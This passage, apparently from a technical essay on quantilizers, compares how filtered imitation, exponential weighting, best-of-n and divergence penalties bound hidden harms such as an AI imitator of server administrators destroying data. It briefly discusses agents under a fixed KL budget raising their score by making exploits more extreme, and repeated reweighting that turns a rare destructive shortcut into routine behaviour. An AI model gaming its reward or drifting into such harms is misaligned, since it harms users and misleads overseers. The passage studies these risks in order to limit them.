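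A mild filter on actions also avoids rewarding luck, because it ranks actions by their expected value when the administrator chose them and keeps the same share in every situation, whether good or bad luck led there. Keeping 89% of actions at each of 20 steps therefore caps the ratio at about 10, even when the server is completely unpredictable. In the upgrade example, only two decisions matter, so the builder could keep the top 32% at each for about the same cap.

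Action filtering is therefore most attractive for short tasks with a few important decisions and a lot of chance. Whole-session filtering suits long tasks in predictable environments. For long tasks in unpredictable environments, ranking people is probably the safest of these options if there are enough people to rank.

### Ranking within each task

Which task comes next is also a matter of luck. If the builder ranks all sessions together, sessions on easy tasks get most of the high scores.

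Suppose that 10,000 of the company's 100,000 sessions involve hard tasks. The builder keeps the top tenth of all sessions, but only 100 of those 10,000 involve hard tasks, so only 1% of the hard sessions are kept. On hard tasks, the imitator can therefore be up to 100 times as likely as the administrators to behave in a given way, even though p is 10%.

In the worst case, all ten destructive sessions involved hard tasks and all ten passed the filter. They make up 1 in 1,000 of the kept sessions, which is within the usual limit. But they are a tenth of the kept sessions on hard tasks, so the imitator destroys data in a tenth of the hard tasks it receives. Hard tasks are still one in ten of all tasks, so it destroys data in 1 task in 100 overall. An audit of only the kept sessions would underestimate this rate by a factor of ten.

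Ranking each session only against others on the same kind of task fixes this. Keeping the best 1,000 hard sessions and the best 9,000 others caps the ratio at ten for both groups, and so for the mixture. Training more heavily on the 100 hard sessions that passed the original filter would restore the share of hard tasks in the training data, but it would not fix the problem. An exact imitator's behavior on hard tasks depends only on the hard sessions it was trained on, and those would still be the same 100.

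The near-determinism theorem has the same requirement, because its α is the share of demonstrations that reach the cutoff from the worst-represented starting situation. Ranking everything together lowers α from 10% to 1% in this example and makes the guarantee more than eight times weaker. A single threshold could also leave some kinds of task with no examples. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* instead sets a separate threshold for single actions in each situation, while top-percent cloning uses one threshold on episode totals.

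Ranking within tasks lowers the average score of the kept set, since even the best tenth of the hard sessions may score lower than an ordinary password reset. The builder also has to decide what counts as the same task. "Database work" may include both routine checks and difficult recoveries, and the checks would again outrank the recoveries within that group. Very narrow groups have too few sessions to rank. With five sessions in a group, the builder can keep one, which caps the ratio at 5 for that group, or none, which leaves the imitator without an example.

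The company could start with the categories in its ticket system, then check how the share of sessions kept varies with anything known before the work began, such as server size, time of day or customer. If the filter keeps 10% of sessions overall but only 2% of those on the oldest servers, the cap for those servers is 50. The builder can then put those servers in a separate group, or use the imitator only on newer ones.

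## Hard cutoff, exponential weights and best-of-n

A hard cutoff that keeps the top 10,000 sessions treats the 10,000th exactly like the best and ignores the 10,001st. Two common alternatives make finer distinctions. The builder can train on every session but give the better ones more weight, or train on all of them equally and choose among several attempts when the system runs. All three methods favor high scores, but they differ in how much they can raise the probability of a rare behavior.

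### The alternatives to a cutoff

Exponential weighting multiplies each demonstration's weight in training by exp(βu), where u is its score and β is a constant the builder chooses. At β = 0, all weights are equal and the method is ordinary behavior cloning. At β = 2, a demonstration that scores one point higher than another counts 7.4 times as much.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, weighted single actions this way, using each action's advantage as its score. They trained an agent on millions of recorded games by human players. The method works without data on how likely the players were to take each action, which human recordings usually lack. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, used the same weights in a method that alternates between collecting new episodes and cloning the stored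 ones, but can also learn from a fixed record.

With best-of-n, the builder trains the imitator on all 100,000 sessions and selects only afterward, using the highest-scoring of the imitator's n attempts at each task. Changing n doesn't require retraining, but the scorer has to work while the system runs. The attempts also have to be reversible or simulated, since an imitator can't restart a live server ten times and keep only the best restart.

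### What each method is best at

As Taylor proved, the cutoff gives the highest expected score for a given maximum density ratio. Exponential weighting gives the highest expected score for a given KL divergence. To see why, write the weighted distribution as

Q_β(x) = D(x) · exp(βu(x)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(βu) under the base D. For any other distribution S, expanding the logarithm gives

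KL(S‖Q_β) = KL(S‖D) − β · E_S[u] + log Z.

The left side is never negative, so

E_S[u] ≤ (KL(S‖D) + log Z) / β.

The two sides are equal only if S is Q_β, so any other distribution whose KL divergence from the base is no larger than Q_β's has a lower expected score.

The same argument shows that Q_β maximizes the expected score minus 1/β times the KL divergence, which is the usual objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. So in theory, penalized reinforcement learning and exponentially weighted cloning have the same target distribution. *DRIFT*, a method for training language models on multi-turn conversations, uses this equivalence to replace reinforcement learning with weighted supervised learning.

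Best-of-n is a compromise between a hard cutoff and exponential weights. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives its exact distribution. The best of n attempts falls at or below a given percentile F, written as a fraction, only if all n attempts do, which has probability Fⁿ. When ties are negligible, an attempt at percentile F becomes n · Fⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was in a single attempt. For n = 10, this multiplier is 10 at the top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median.

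That formula is also an exponential weighting, with log F in place of the score and β = n − 1. Since log F can't exceed zero, no attempt's weight can exceed n. This cap also holds with ties and for any scorer. Best-of-n can output a destructive attempt only if at least one of the n attempts is destructive, and the probability of that is at most n times the rate for a single attempt.

### A comparison with normally distributed scores

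The table below assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the imitator copies its training distribution exactly. Mean scores are in standard deviations above the administrators' average. The last column covers the case where the ten destructive sessions have the ten highest scores.

| Method | Highest density ratio | KL, nats | Mean score | Rate of destroyed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
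| Top 10% | 10 | 2.303 | 1.755 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.403 | 1.539 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Best of 26 | 26 | 2.297 | 1.98 | 1 in 385 |
| Exponential weights, β = 2.146 | No limit | 2.303 | 2.146 | 1 in 17 |
| The same weights, clipped | 10 | 1.24 | 1.50 | 1 in 1,000 |

When the KL divergence is about 2.3 nats, exponential weighting has the highest mean score and the cutoff has the lowest. When the maximum ratio is 10, the cutoff has the highest mean score. Best of 10 does worse than the top tenth because there is a 35% chance that none of the ten attempts comes from the top tenth.

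Exponential weighting gets its extra score from a small number of sessions. With β = 2.146, a session four standard deviations above average becomes about 530 times as likely. Only the best 1.6% of sessions become more than 10 times as likely, but they carry half the total weight. If something harmful is common among those sessions, the imitator will do it far more often than one trained on the top tenth. If the harm is concentrated in sessions just above the 90th percentile, exponential weighting is safer, because it gives those sessions less weight than the cutoff does.

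Exponential weighting is also sensitive to faulty scores. Suppose a bug in the scorer records a negative completion time for one session, which puts it 6.4 standard deviations above average. That session then has about as much weight as the other 99,999 combined. A cutoff uses only the order of the scores, so the faulty session would be one of the 10,000 it keeps.

### Putting a cap back on exponential weights

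For any weighting scheme, the highest density ratio is the largest weight divided by the average weight. A builder can calculate this from the recorded demonstrations before training. For a hard cutoff, the largest weight is 1 and the average is p, which gives the familiar 1/p.

An upper limit on the scores always caps the ratio. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average m, the ratio can't exceed exp(β(1 − m)), because the average weight is at least exp(βm). With an average score of 0.6 and β = 4, the cap is about 5. Converting the scores to percentile ranks makes the cap easy to choose in advance. With ranks from 0 to 1, β = 10 gives a cap of almost exactly 10, and the distribution is close to that of best-of-10.

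Clipping the weights limits the density ratio for any score. Peng and colleagues clip theirs for a different reason, which is that a few very large weights can make training unstable. For the weights in the table, clipping every session above 1.88 standard deviations to the same weight lowers the maximum ratio to 10. It also lowers the mean score to 1.50, which is less than the cutoff achieves with the same cap. A builder who only cares about the cap has no reason to prefer clipped exponential weights, although they do keep more variety in the training data.

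Weighting individual commands multiplies the ratios over a session, as filtering them does, but exponential weights based on advantages can avoid the huge caps that filtering produced. If the server is predictable, the advantages in a session add up to the session's total score minus the average score people get from the same starting point. The product of the command weights is therefore exp(β × that difference). Dividing by the average weight in each situation never increases this product, because the average advantage is zero and so the average weight is at least 1.

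With total scores between 0 and 1 and β = 2.303, no session can become more than ten times as likely, however many commands it contains. By contrast, keeping the top tenth of commands at each of 20 steps can make a session up to 10^20 times as likely.

This result holds only if the advantages are exact. If each estimate can be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the errors over 20 commands can raise the cap by another factor of 10,000. The result also fails if the server is unpredictable, because a session with repeated bad luck and repeated good recoveries can have a large total advantage without a large total score.

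### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which papers on language models often give as the exact value. The true value is lower when the model is likely to produce the same output more than once, because extra attempts then change little.

In the earlier full-disk example, where administrators add storage a quarter of the time, best of 10 adds storage 94% of the time. Its KL divergence from the administrators is 1.13 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. As n grows, the true divergence approaches log 4, or 1.39 nats, but the formula grows without limit. The highest density ratio also stays below 4, since an action that people take a quarter of the time can't become more than four times as likely.

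The formula is nearly exact for long sessions. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If no single session has a probability above one in 100,000, the error for best of 10 is under 0.002 nats.

Best of 10 has a lower KL divergence than the top tenth because it still produces some mediocre sessions, which a cutoff would exclude. The lower divergence doesn't make it safer in the worst case, because both have the same cap of 10.

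The builder can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing 100 attempts and choosing one at random from the best ten. The cap is still 10, since each attempt has at most a one-in-ten chance of being used. The mean score comes close to that of the top tenth, but this takes ten times as much computation as best of 10. The builder can also draw one attempt at a time and use the first that exceeds the cutoff score from the human record. If the imitator is exact, this takes ten draws on average and gives exactly the filtered distribution. If the imitator passes the cutoff less often than people do, the cap rises accordingly.

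The builder can also apply best-of-n to the human recordings by dividing the 100,000 sessions into random groups of ten and training on the best session from each group. The trained model then needs no scorer at run time. This selects less strongly than keeping the top 10,000 sessions from a single ranking, but it is useful if an expert can pick the best of ten sessions without being able to score each one.

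These caps apply to complete sessions. Choosing the best of ten at every command multiplies them, just as filtering every command does.

### When a KL limit does not bound hidden cost

We may have measured the KL divergence between an agent trained with a KL penalty and the base distribution without knowing a cap on how much more likely the agent makes any action. How much that divergence limits hidden harm depends on how quickly harms become rarer in the base distribution as they get more severe.

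Kwa and colleagues prove their result about heavy tails by moving a little probability onto very costly outcomes. To add about C to the average cost, it is enough to make costs above some large threshold t occur C/t of the time. The price in KL divergence is at most about

(C/t) · log(1 / P(cost > t)).

If the chance of a cost above t falls exponentially, as e^(−t), the logarithm equals t and the KL divergence required is about C nats at any threshold. In the earlier example, where the chance falls only as 1/t², the logarithm is 2 log t, which grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence required shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises.

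Light tails, meaning tails that shrink at least exponentially, restore a limit. The inequality that proved exponential weighting optimal also works with the hidden cost c in place of the score. For any positive λ,

E_S[c] ≤ (KL(S‖D) + log E_D[exp(λc)]) / λ.

The right side is a finite bound only if the average of exp(λc) is finite for some λ > 0, which is true when c has light tails but not when it has heavy tails.

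Suppose the hidden cost is downtime, exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute per session. An agent within 2.303 nats of the administrators can cause at most 4.9 minutes per session on average. A filter that keeps a tenth of sessions can average at most 3.3 minutes, which happens if it keeps those with the most downtime. The KL limit is fairly informative here, though it allows more harm than the filter. But light tails don't always make a KL limit useful. Destroyed data has a cost of 0 or 1, which is as light-tailed as possible, and a limit of 2.303 nats still allowed it in nearly a third of sessions.

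Kwa and colleagues also study a hard threshold on the score, and find that heavy tails undermine it differently. They treat the score as true quality plus an independent error. If the error has a much heavier tail than the quality, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to its base level, because extreme scores almost always come from extreme errors. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. A strict cutoff can therefore lose its benefit while still capping hidden harm.

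Whether the scorer's errors are independent of session quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. In one counterexample, the scorer is exact for very good and very bad sessions but noisy for ordinary ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet overrated ordinary sessions would make up most of those with the very highest scores.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, one model's scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of heavy tails. This suggests that the scoring errors are light-tailed too, though they are probably not independent of quality. It isn't evidence about harms the scorer doesn't measure, such as a company's losses from outages or deleted data, which could easily be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are.

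The proof also shows only that harmful distributions with a small KL divergence exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both grow large. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, because an agent trained this way can raise its score by making its exploits more extreme without making them more frequent.

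### Limiting the chi-squared divergence instead

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. Making a session 1,000 times as likely adds 6.9 per occurrence to the KL divergence, but 999 to the chi-squared divergence.

This gives a better limit on hidden cost. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average cost can exceed its base level by at most the standard deviation of the cost in the base times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. For destroyed data, the standard deviation is 0.01, so an agent with a chi-squared divergence of 9, the same as the top tenth, can destroy data in at most about 3% of sessions. The corresponding limit was 32% from KL and 0.1% from the cap on the ratio.

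The chi-squared limit also works for heavy-tailed costs, but only if their variance is finite. The 1/t² example narrowly misses this condition. A cap on the density ratio requires only that the average cost be finite.

For a given chi-squared divergence, the expected score is highest when the weights are zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. For normal scores and a divergence of 9, the threshold is about 0.95 standard deviations and the mean score is 1.87. A session four standard deviations above average becomes about 33 times as likely, compared with 10 times under the cutoff and 530 times under exponential weights. Linear weights are a reasonable middle option for a builder who wants to reward the very best sessions more than a cutoff does, and clipping the weights caps how much more likely any session can become.

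Laidlaw and colleagues also found that it matters how the divergence is measured. The usual penalty compares the agent's choices with the base policy's in each situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, an agent could stay close to the base policy by this measure, giving only slightly less insulin each time, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Comparing how often each policy reaches each situation reveals this drift. The penalty on choices failed to improve on the base policy in two of the five environments, including the insulin simulation.

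### From filtering toward reinforcement learning

The methods so far fix each session's weight before training. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, propose weights that change as the model learns.

They start by showing that filtered cloning is already a weak form of reinforcement learning. Let R(x) be 1 if session x passes the filter and 0 otherwise. The probability that a model S produces a passing session is

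E_D[(S(x)/D(x)) · R(x)].

Since any positive number r is at least 1 + log r, this probability is at least E_D[R(x) · log S(x)] plus a constant. Maximizing that expression is the same as cloning the sessions that passed. Filtered cloning therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate, but that bound loosens as the model moves away from the base.

Importance-weighted fine-tuning tightens the bound. Each passing session x gets a weight of q(x)/D(x), where q(x) is its probability under a slightly older copy of the model in training and D(x) is its probability under the human demonstrators. Sessions that the model is more likely to produce than people were get more weight, which makes them more likely still. If q matched the current model exactly, training would directly maximize the pass rate, as reinforcement learning does. The method needs a second model to estimate D. *On the Generalization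 of SFT* (2025) reports that importance weighting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some math tests.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the method with a choice between two levers. The left one succeeds half the time and the right one always does. People pull each equally often, so three quarters of their attempts succeed. A clone of the successful attempts pulls the right lever two times in three. That is 4/3 times as often as people do, which equals the 1/p cap for p = 3/4. With importance weights, every further round of training doubles the odds of pulling the right lever. The model ends up always pulling it, which is twice the human rate.

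The same process can turn a rare harm into normal behavior. Suppose administrators use a destructive shortcut in 1 session in 10,000. Sessions with the shortcut always pass the filter, while ordinary sessions pass a tenth of the time, when they get lucky with the server. In the first round, all the weights are 1, so the method is filtered cloning and the shortcut appears in about 1 session in 1,000. If the model fits the weighted record exactly in each round, the rate rises to 1%, 9%, 50% and 91% over the next four rounds. Reweighting the old sessions has the same effect as filtering repeatedly, even though the company has collected no new ones.

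If passing depended only on what the administrator did, all the passing sessions would be equally good and exact training would stay at the filtered distribution. Even then, training would not correct the model if it drifted toward a few of those sessions.

Limiting the weights can restore a cap. If every passing session has a weight between a and b, the highest density ratio is at most (b/a)/p. Qin and Springenberg clip the weight at each step to between 0.2 and 1.8 in their language-model experiments, then clip the total. A cap requires the second clip because 20 steps at 1.8 multiply to about 127,000. If a builder also limited the whole session's weight to between 0.2 and 1.8, keeping the top tenth would give a cap of 90.

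The lower limit on these weights matters as much as the upper one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes filtered cloning and several kinds of reinforcement learning as one method with different limits. Setting both limits to 1 for the good examples and discarding the bad ones gives filtered cloning, while limits of 0 and infinity give reinforcement learning with full importance weights. With limits of 0 and 1, the destructive shortcut would stay at about 1 in 1,000, but the model would still eventually stop pulling the left lever, because a weight can shrink to 0. Filtered cloning keeps the model close to the original data, which Le Roux and colleagues consider a drawback but which is the reason to use it for limiting hidden harm.

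Another method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, weights each demonstration by the probability the model currently gives it. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) show in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this creates a similar feedback loop, in which the model concentrates on fewer and fewer examples. They add a KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point, which made training more stable and improved test results. Their penalty averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over the starting model's outputs instead of the new model's, so it mainly penalizes making common behaviors rarer and is even weaker against rare harms than the usual KL penalty. If the starting model destroyed data in 1 session in 10,000, a limit of 2.303 nats on this form of KL divergence would let the new model do so in about 90% of sessions.

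## Choosing the fraction and the number of demonstrations

Keeping a smaller fraction of the sessions raises their average score, but it also raises the upper bound on hidden harm and leaves fewer sessions to train on. The right fraction depends on how much harm the base already contains and how many sessions the company has recorded.

### Weighing the score against the hidden cost

The simplest method starts from the highest rate of harm the company will accept. The smallest fraction it can safely keep is the base rate of harm divided by that maximum. If administrators destroy data in 1 session in 10,000 and the company can tolerate 1 in 500, it has to keep at least 5%. If the company doesn't know the base rate well, it has to keep a larger fraction. An audit that finds no damage in 3,000 random sessions shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, so the company would have to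 keep at least half of its sessions.

A company that can put score and harm on one scale can also calculate the guaranteed result for each fraction p. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the average hidden cost in the base is 0.05 standard deviations of score, as it would be if one session in 10,000 destroyed data and each loss were as bad as a drop of 500 standard deviations in score. The guaranteed result is then the gain in score minus 0.05/p.

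| Fraction kept (p) | Gain in score | Highest possible hidden cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 1.400 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.5 | 1.26 |
| 5% | 2.063 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 2% | 2.421 | 2.5 | −0.08 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 5 | −2.34 |
| 0.1% | 3.367 | 50 | −46.6 |

The best fraction is about 10.5%. Cutting it from 10% to 1% adds 0.91 standard deviations to the score, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.70, but each cut multiplies the possible harm by ten.

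The builder can find the best cutoff for any set of scores by adding sessions one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. To calculate the guarantee at each point, the builder subtracts the estimated hidden cost of the whole record from the total score of the sessions kept so far, then divides the result by the number kept. Adding the next session raises the guarantee as long as that session's score is higher than the current guarantee. The best cutoff is therefore where the two are equal, which in this example is 1.26 standard deviations above the average score.

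| Average hidden cost in the base | Best fraction | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 2.72 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.94 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 1.26 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 82% | −0.90 |

Keeping too few sessions is a worse mistake than keeping too many. If the builder keeps 10% but the true hidden cost is 0.2 instead of 0.05, the guarantee falls to −0.25, slightly worse than the −0.2 from cloning every session. Keeping 20% would have guaranteed 0.40, and it lowers the guarantee by only about 0.1 if the original estimate was right.

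An imperfect score is also a reason to choose a larger fraction. If quality rises only half as fast as the score, the best fraction in the first example goes from about 10% to 18%. But all these figures are for the case where every harmful session passes the filter. A company that has scored its past incidents and found that few pass can justify a smaller fraction.

### Whether the gain is worth the expense

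In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn objects that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for little selection, and suspects that the same computation would help more if it were used to train a bigger model for longer. The returns are indeed small when scores are normally distributed. The best of ten attempts averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a hundred averages 2.51, so ten times the computation adds less than one standard deviation.

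Training on filtered data avoids running the model several times for each task. For a million tasks, best-of-10 runs the imitator ten million times, while a clone of the top tenth runs a million times. But filtering requires more recordings, because nine out of ten never reach the training set. This adds little expense for a company that records its administrators anyway, but a noticeable expense for one that pays people to produce demonstrations.

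In imitation learning, a bigger model is also a poor substitute for selecting the best demonstrations, because copying the full record more accurately only brings the imitator closer to the administrators' average performance.

### Effective sample size

A cutoff at 10% leaves 10,000 of the company's 100,000 sessions. Exponential weighting keeps all 100,000, but most of them have so little weight that they barely affect training. To compare the two, statisticians use the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted demonstrations that would give the same statistical precision. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, give the usual definition for weights w:

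effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

If k sessions have equal weight and the rest have none, this equals k. For a cutoff, it is therefore pN, where N is the number of recorded sessions.

In a large record, the effective sample size is close to N divided by one plus the chi-squared divergence from the base. When scores are normal, exponential weighting with constant β has a KL divergence of β²/2, and one plus its chi-squared divergence is exp(β²), or exp(2 · KL). Setting the KL divergence to log(1/p), the same as for the cutoff, gives 1/p². The effective sample size is then

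p²N.

At the same KL divergence as a 10% cutoff, exponential weighting uses the equivalent of 1,000 sessions, or 1% of the record, while the cutoff uses 10,000. At the KL divergence of a 1% cutoff, exponential weighting uses the equivalent of 10 sessions, while the cutoff uses 1,000.

No weighting with the cutoff's KL divergence of log(1/p) can have an effective sample size above pN, which is the cutoff's, because one plus the chi-squared divergence is always at least exp(KL), as Agapiou and colleagues note. They also show that the root-mean-square error in estimating the average of any quantity between −1 and 1 is at most 2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. This bound is 0.02 for the cutoff and 0.063 for exponential weights. Exponential weighting is less precise but has a higher average score (2.15 standard deviations instead of 1.76).

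Clipping the weights recovers most of the data. Capping the density ratio at 10, as in the earlier comparison, raises the effective sample size from about 1,000 to about 18,000 but lowers the average score to 1.50. *ALOE* (2026) clips exponential weights for a similar reason when training robots, so that no single recorded action has too much influence.

The p²N figure may be too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that sample sizes calculated from the variance are often much larger than necessary. When the logarithm of the density ratio stays close to its average, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, and here exp(KL) equals 1/p. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives an example in which the exp(KL) threshold still applies even though the variance is infinite. For the exponential weights in the example,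 though, the logarithm doesn't stay very close to its average, since its standard deviation is 2.1 and its average is only 2.3.

The effective sample size is low because a few sessions have very large weights. The sum of squared weights depends mostly on sessions about 4.3 standard deviations above average, and a record of 100,000 sessions contains roughly one that good. If the record happens to contain none, the measured effective sample size will be too high. If it contains two, they may visibly affect the imitator, so the builder should look at the most heavily weighted sessions individually.

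### How many demonstrations to record

Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how far an imitator trained on a finite number of top demonstrations can fall short of an exact clone of the top fraction. Apart from a constant factor, the shortfall in expected total reward is at most

C · H² · [√b · (log(M/δ) / (pN))^(1/4) + √e].

H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. M is the number of different policies that the model could learn, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The constant b limits how much the model's log-probabilities can vary, and e is the imitation error that would remain with unlimited data. (The corollary in the paper's appendix has 1 − p in place of p, which looks like a slip, since the main text counts pN demonstrations.)

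To find C, compare how often the exact clone meets each situation with how often that situation occurs in the kept demonstrations. C is the largest of these ratios. It can be large when the filter keeps demonstrations that went well by luck. In the earlier upgrade example, the disk filled up in 1% of the kept sessions, but the clone meets a full disk half the time, so C is at least 50.

Because of the fourth root, halving the first term takes 16 times as many demonstrations. The fourth root also limits how much filtering increases this term. Keeping the top tenth of demonstrations multiplies it by 1.8, and keeping the top hundredth multiplies it by 3.2.

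Newer results are more encouraging about long tasks. Foster and colleagues show that if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and one model handles every step, the shortfall is at most proportional to R · log(M)/n, where R is the largest possible total reward and n is the number of demonstrations. This bound doesn't depend separately on the number of steps. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloning a trained agent worked about as well for long episodes as for short ones, given the same number of episodes. But people don't always act the same way in the same situation, and for demonstrators who vary, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the episode length.

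When the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of sessions kept, both it and the hidden cost scale as 1/p, so the builder can add them. Suppose an imitator trained on 5,000 sessions falls one standard deviation short of an exact clone. With N recorded sessions and a hidden cost of 0.05, the guaranteed result is the gain in score minus (0.05 + 5,000/N)/p.

| Sessions recorded | Best fraction | Sessions kept | Guaranteed result |
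|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61% | 6,100 | −0.27 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 18,000 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 11% | 113,000 | 1.21 |
| No limit | 10.5% | No limit | 1.26 |

With 10,000 sessions, the company does best to discard only the worst two fifths. More recordings allow a stricter filter, but beyond a million sessions the hidden cost determines the best fraction, and recording more adds almost nothing. The figure of 5,000 is only an assumption, and a builder would have to measure it by training on random subsets of different sizes and seeing how quickly performance improves.

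Small records also make the harm less predictable. Suppose the company records only 1,000 sessions and keeps 100. About nine in ten such records will contain no sessions that destroy data. The rest will usually contain one, and if it passes the filter, it makes up 1% of the training set. Averaged over all possible records, the share of destructive sessions in the training set is still at most about 1 in 1,000, as the bound requires. But the company has only one record, and it can't tell from the scores whether that record includes a destructive session.

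### When the best behavior is too rare to select

In long tasks, even a huge record may not contain a session that is good throughout. If administrators choose the best command half the time at each of 20 independent steps, only about one session in a million will have the best command at every step. The builder would have to keep roughly that fraction of sessions to match an administrator who always chooses the best command.

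Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where a moderate filter makes the results worse. At the start of each episode, the demonstrators choose each of two branches half the time. In the better branch, the right action earns 1 point, but they take it a tenth of the time. In the worse branch, the right action earns half a point, and they take it half the time. They earn no more points after their first wrong action.

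A total of k points takes k right actions in the better branch, which has a probability of about 0.1^k. In the worse branch it takes 2k right actions, but the probability is higher, about 0.25^k. Most episodes with a fairly good total therefore come from the worse branch, and cloning them teaches the imitator to choose it. Only the better branch can produce totals above H/2, and these occur at most about once in 2 · 10^(H/2) episodes, which is once in 20 billion with 20 steps.

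The environment in this example is completely predictable, so luck isn't the cause. A method that estimates the value of each action separately would find the better branch from a modest number of recordings, because every individual action appears often. But a builder who wants the protection of the cost bound shouldn't try to match the best possible policy in such a task by any method, because an agent that always does what people do once in 20 billion episodes can also make other very rare behavior routine.

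### Getting more from the discarded sessions

In *Curriculum Offline Imitating Learning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues call the basic difficulty the quantity-quality dilemma. They cloned the top 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the episodes that a simulated walking robot produced while it was learning. All four imitators were mediocre. The smaller sets had better episodes but too few of them, so small errors built up as the robot walked. The larger sets contained too many bad episodes.

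They found that an imitator needs fewer demonstrations if it already behaves somewhat like the demonstrator. On a simulated hopping robot, a model that started from random behavior needed many episodes to imitate an expert well. A model that started from a policy two thirds of the way through training did well with every number of episodes they tried, even one. Their method therefore trains the imitator in stages. At each stage, the imitator learns from the recorded episodes most similar to its current behavior, and the method removes episodes that score below a rising minimum.

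A builder with human recordings can use a simpler version of this by training an imitator on all 100,000 sessions and then only on the top 10,000. The imitator still learns from the other 90,000 how a terminal works and what ordinary commands do. If the second stage fits its sessions exactly, the cap is still 10. With more stages, the cap depends on the share of sessions used in the last stage, which may be much smaller than the builder intended.

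Return-conditioned learning instead uses every session in a single stage. The model learns to predict actions with each session's final score as an extra input, and at run time the builder specifies a high score. *Decision Transformer* works this way. If the model is exact and the builder specifies only that the score be above the top-tenth cutoff, it chooses actions with the same probabilities as an exact clone of the top tenth. It therefore has the same cap in a predictable environment and the same bias toward lucky sessions in an unpredictable one.

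The benefit depends on whether low-scoring sessions contain anything useful. An administrator who works slowly may still use every command correctly, and a conditioned model can learn the commands from that session without copying the pace. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that conditioned models did well on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand moving a pen, where the demonstrators were good but not optimal and the reward gave frequent feedback. They compared this with percentage cloning, which kept at most a tenth of the data, or two or three episodes.

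The theory doesn't guarantee that return-conditioned learning is better than filtering. Its bound uses N in place of pN, but is also divided by the share of demonstrations that reach the requested score. If that share is 10%, the bound becomes ten times larger, while filtering at 10% makes it only 1.8 times larger. A model trained on every score can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the rare high scores, which are the only ones the builder requests.

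Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used a similar method to train a robot on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, using text labels to mark whether each action was better than a set threshold. They chose labels over exponential weights because weighting effectively discards much of the data. After further practice and human corrections, the robot completed some of the hardest tasks more than twice as many times per hour. But when they trained on human demonstrations of a single task, they got slightly better results by labeling every action as good, which amounts to cloning all of them.

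Asking the model for a score that nobody achieved removes the protection, because its response then depends on how it extrapolates. Asking for the top 5% of recorded scores makes the model a quantilizer with p = 5%, but a perfect score may not match any recorded session.

The same applies to prompting a language model. In a 2021 forum comment, *RyanCarey's Shortform*, Carey points out that a prompted model can be seen as a quantilizer whose p is the probability that a human would write the prompt. A specific 20-word prompt might have a probability of 10^(−30) among all human text, so the cap relative to that text would be 10^30. This is a worst case, and text that follows a request to restart a server is probably harmless. But to get a useful bound, a builder needs to know how often people cause harm when they receive that particular request, rather than how often they do in general.

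### Filtering in rounds

If demonstrations are scarce, the builder can also let the imitator attempt new tasks, keep the top fraction p of those attempts and train on them. As with any repeated selection, the caps multiply, so after k rounds the cap is p^(−k).

If scores depend only on behavior and each imitator exactly matches the distribution of its training data, k rounds of keeping the top fraction p give the same distribution as a single round that keeps the top p^k, because the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. Three rounds at 10% therefore raise the average score by 3.37 standard deviations and allow up to 1,000 times the administrators' rate of harm.

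Filtering in rounds makes this easy to overlook. A single filter at 0.1% would leave 100 of the company's sessions, and the builder would notice that this is too few. With rounds, the imitator can supply 100,000 new sessions each time, so 10,000 are left after every round. But the new sessions contain no further evidence about what people do, and each imitator also copies the mistakes of the previous one. To hold the total cap at ten over three rounds, the builder would have to keep 46% of the sessions in each.

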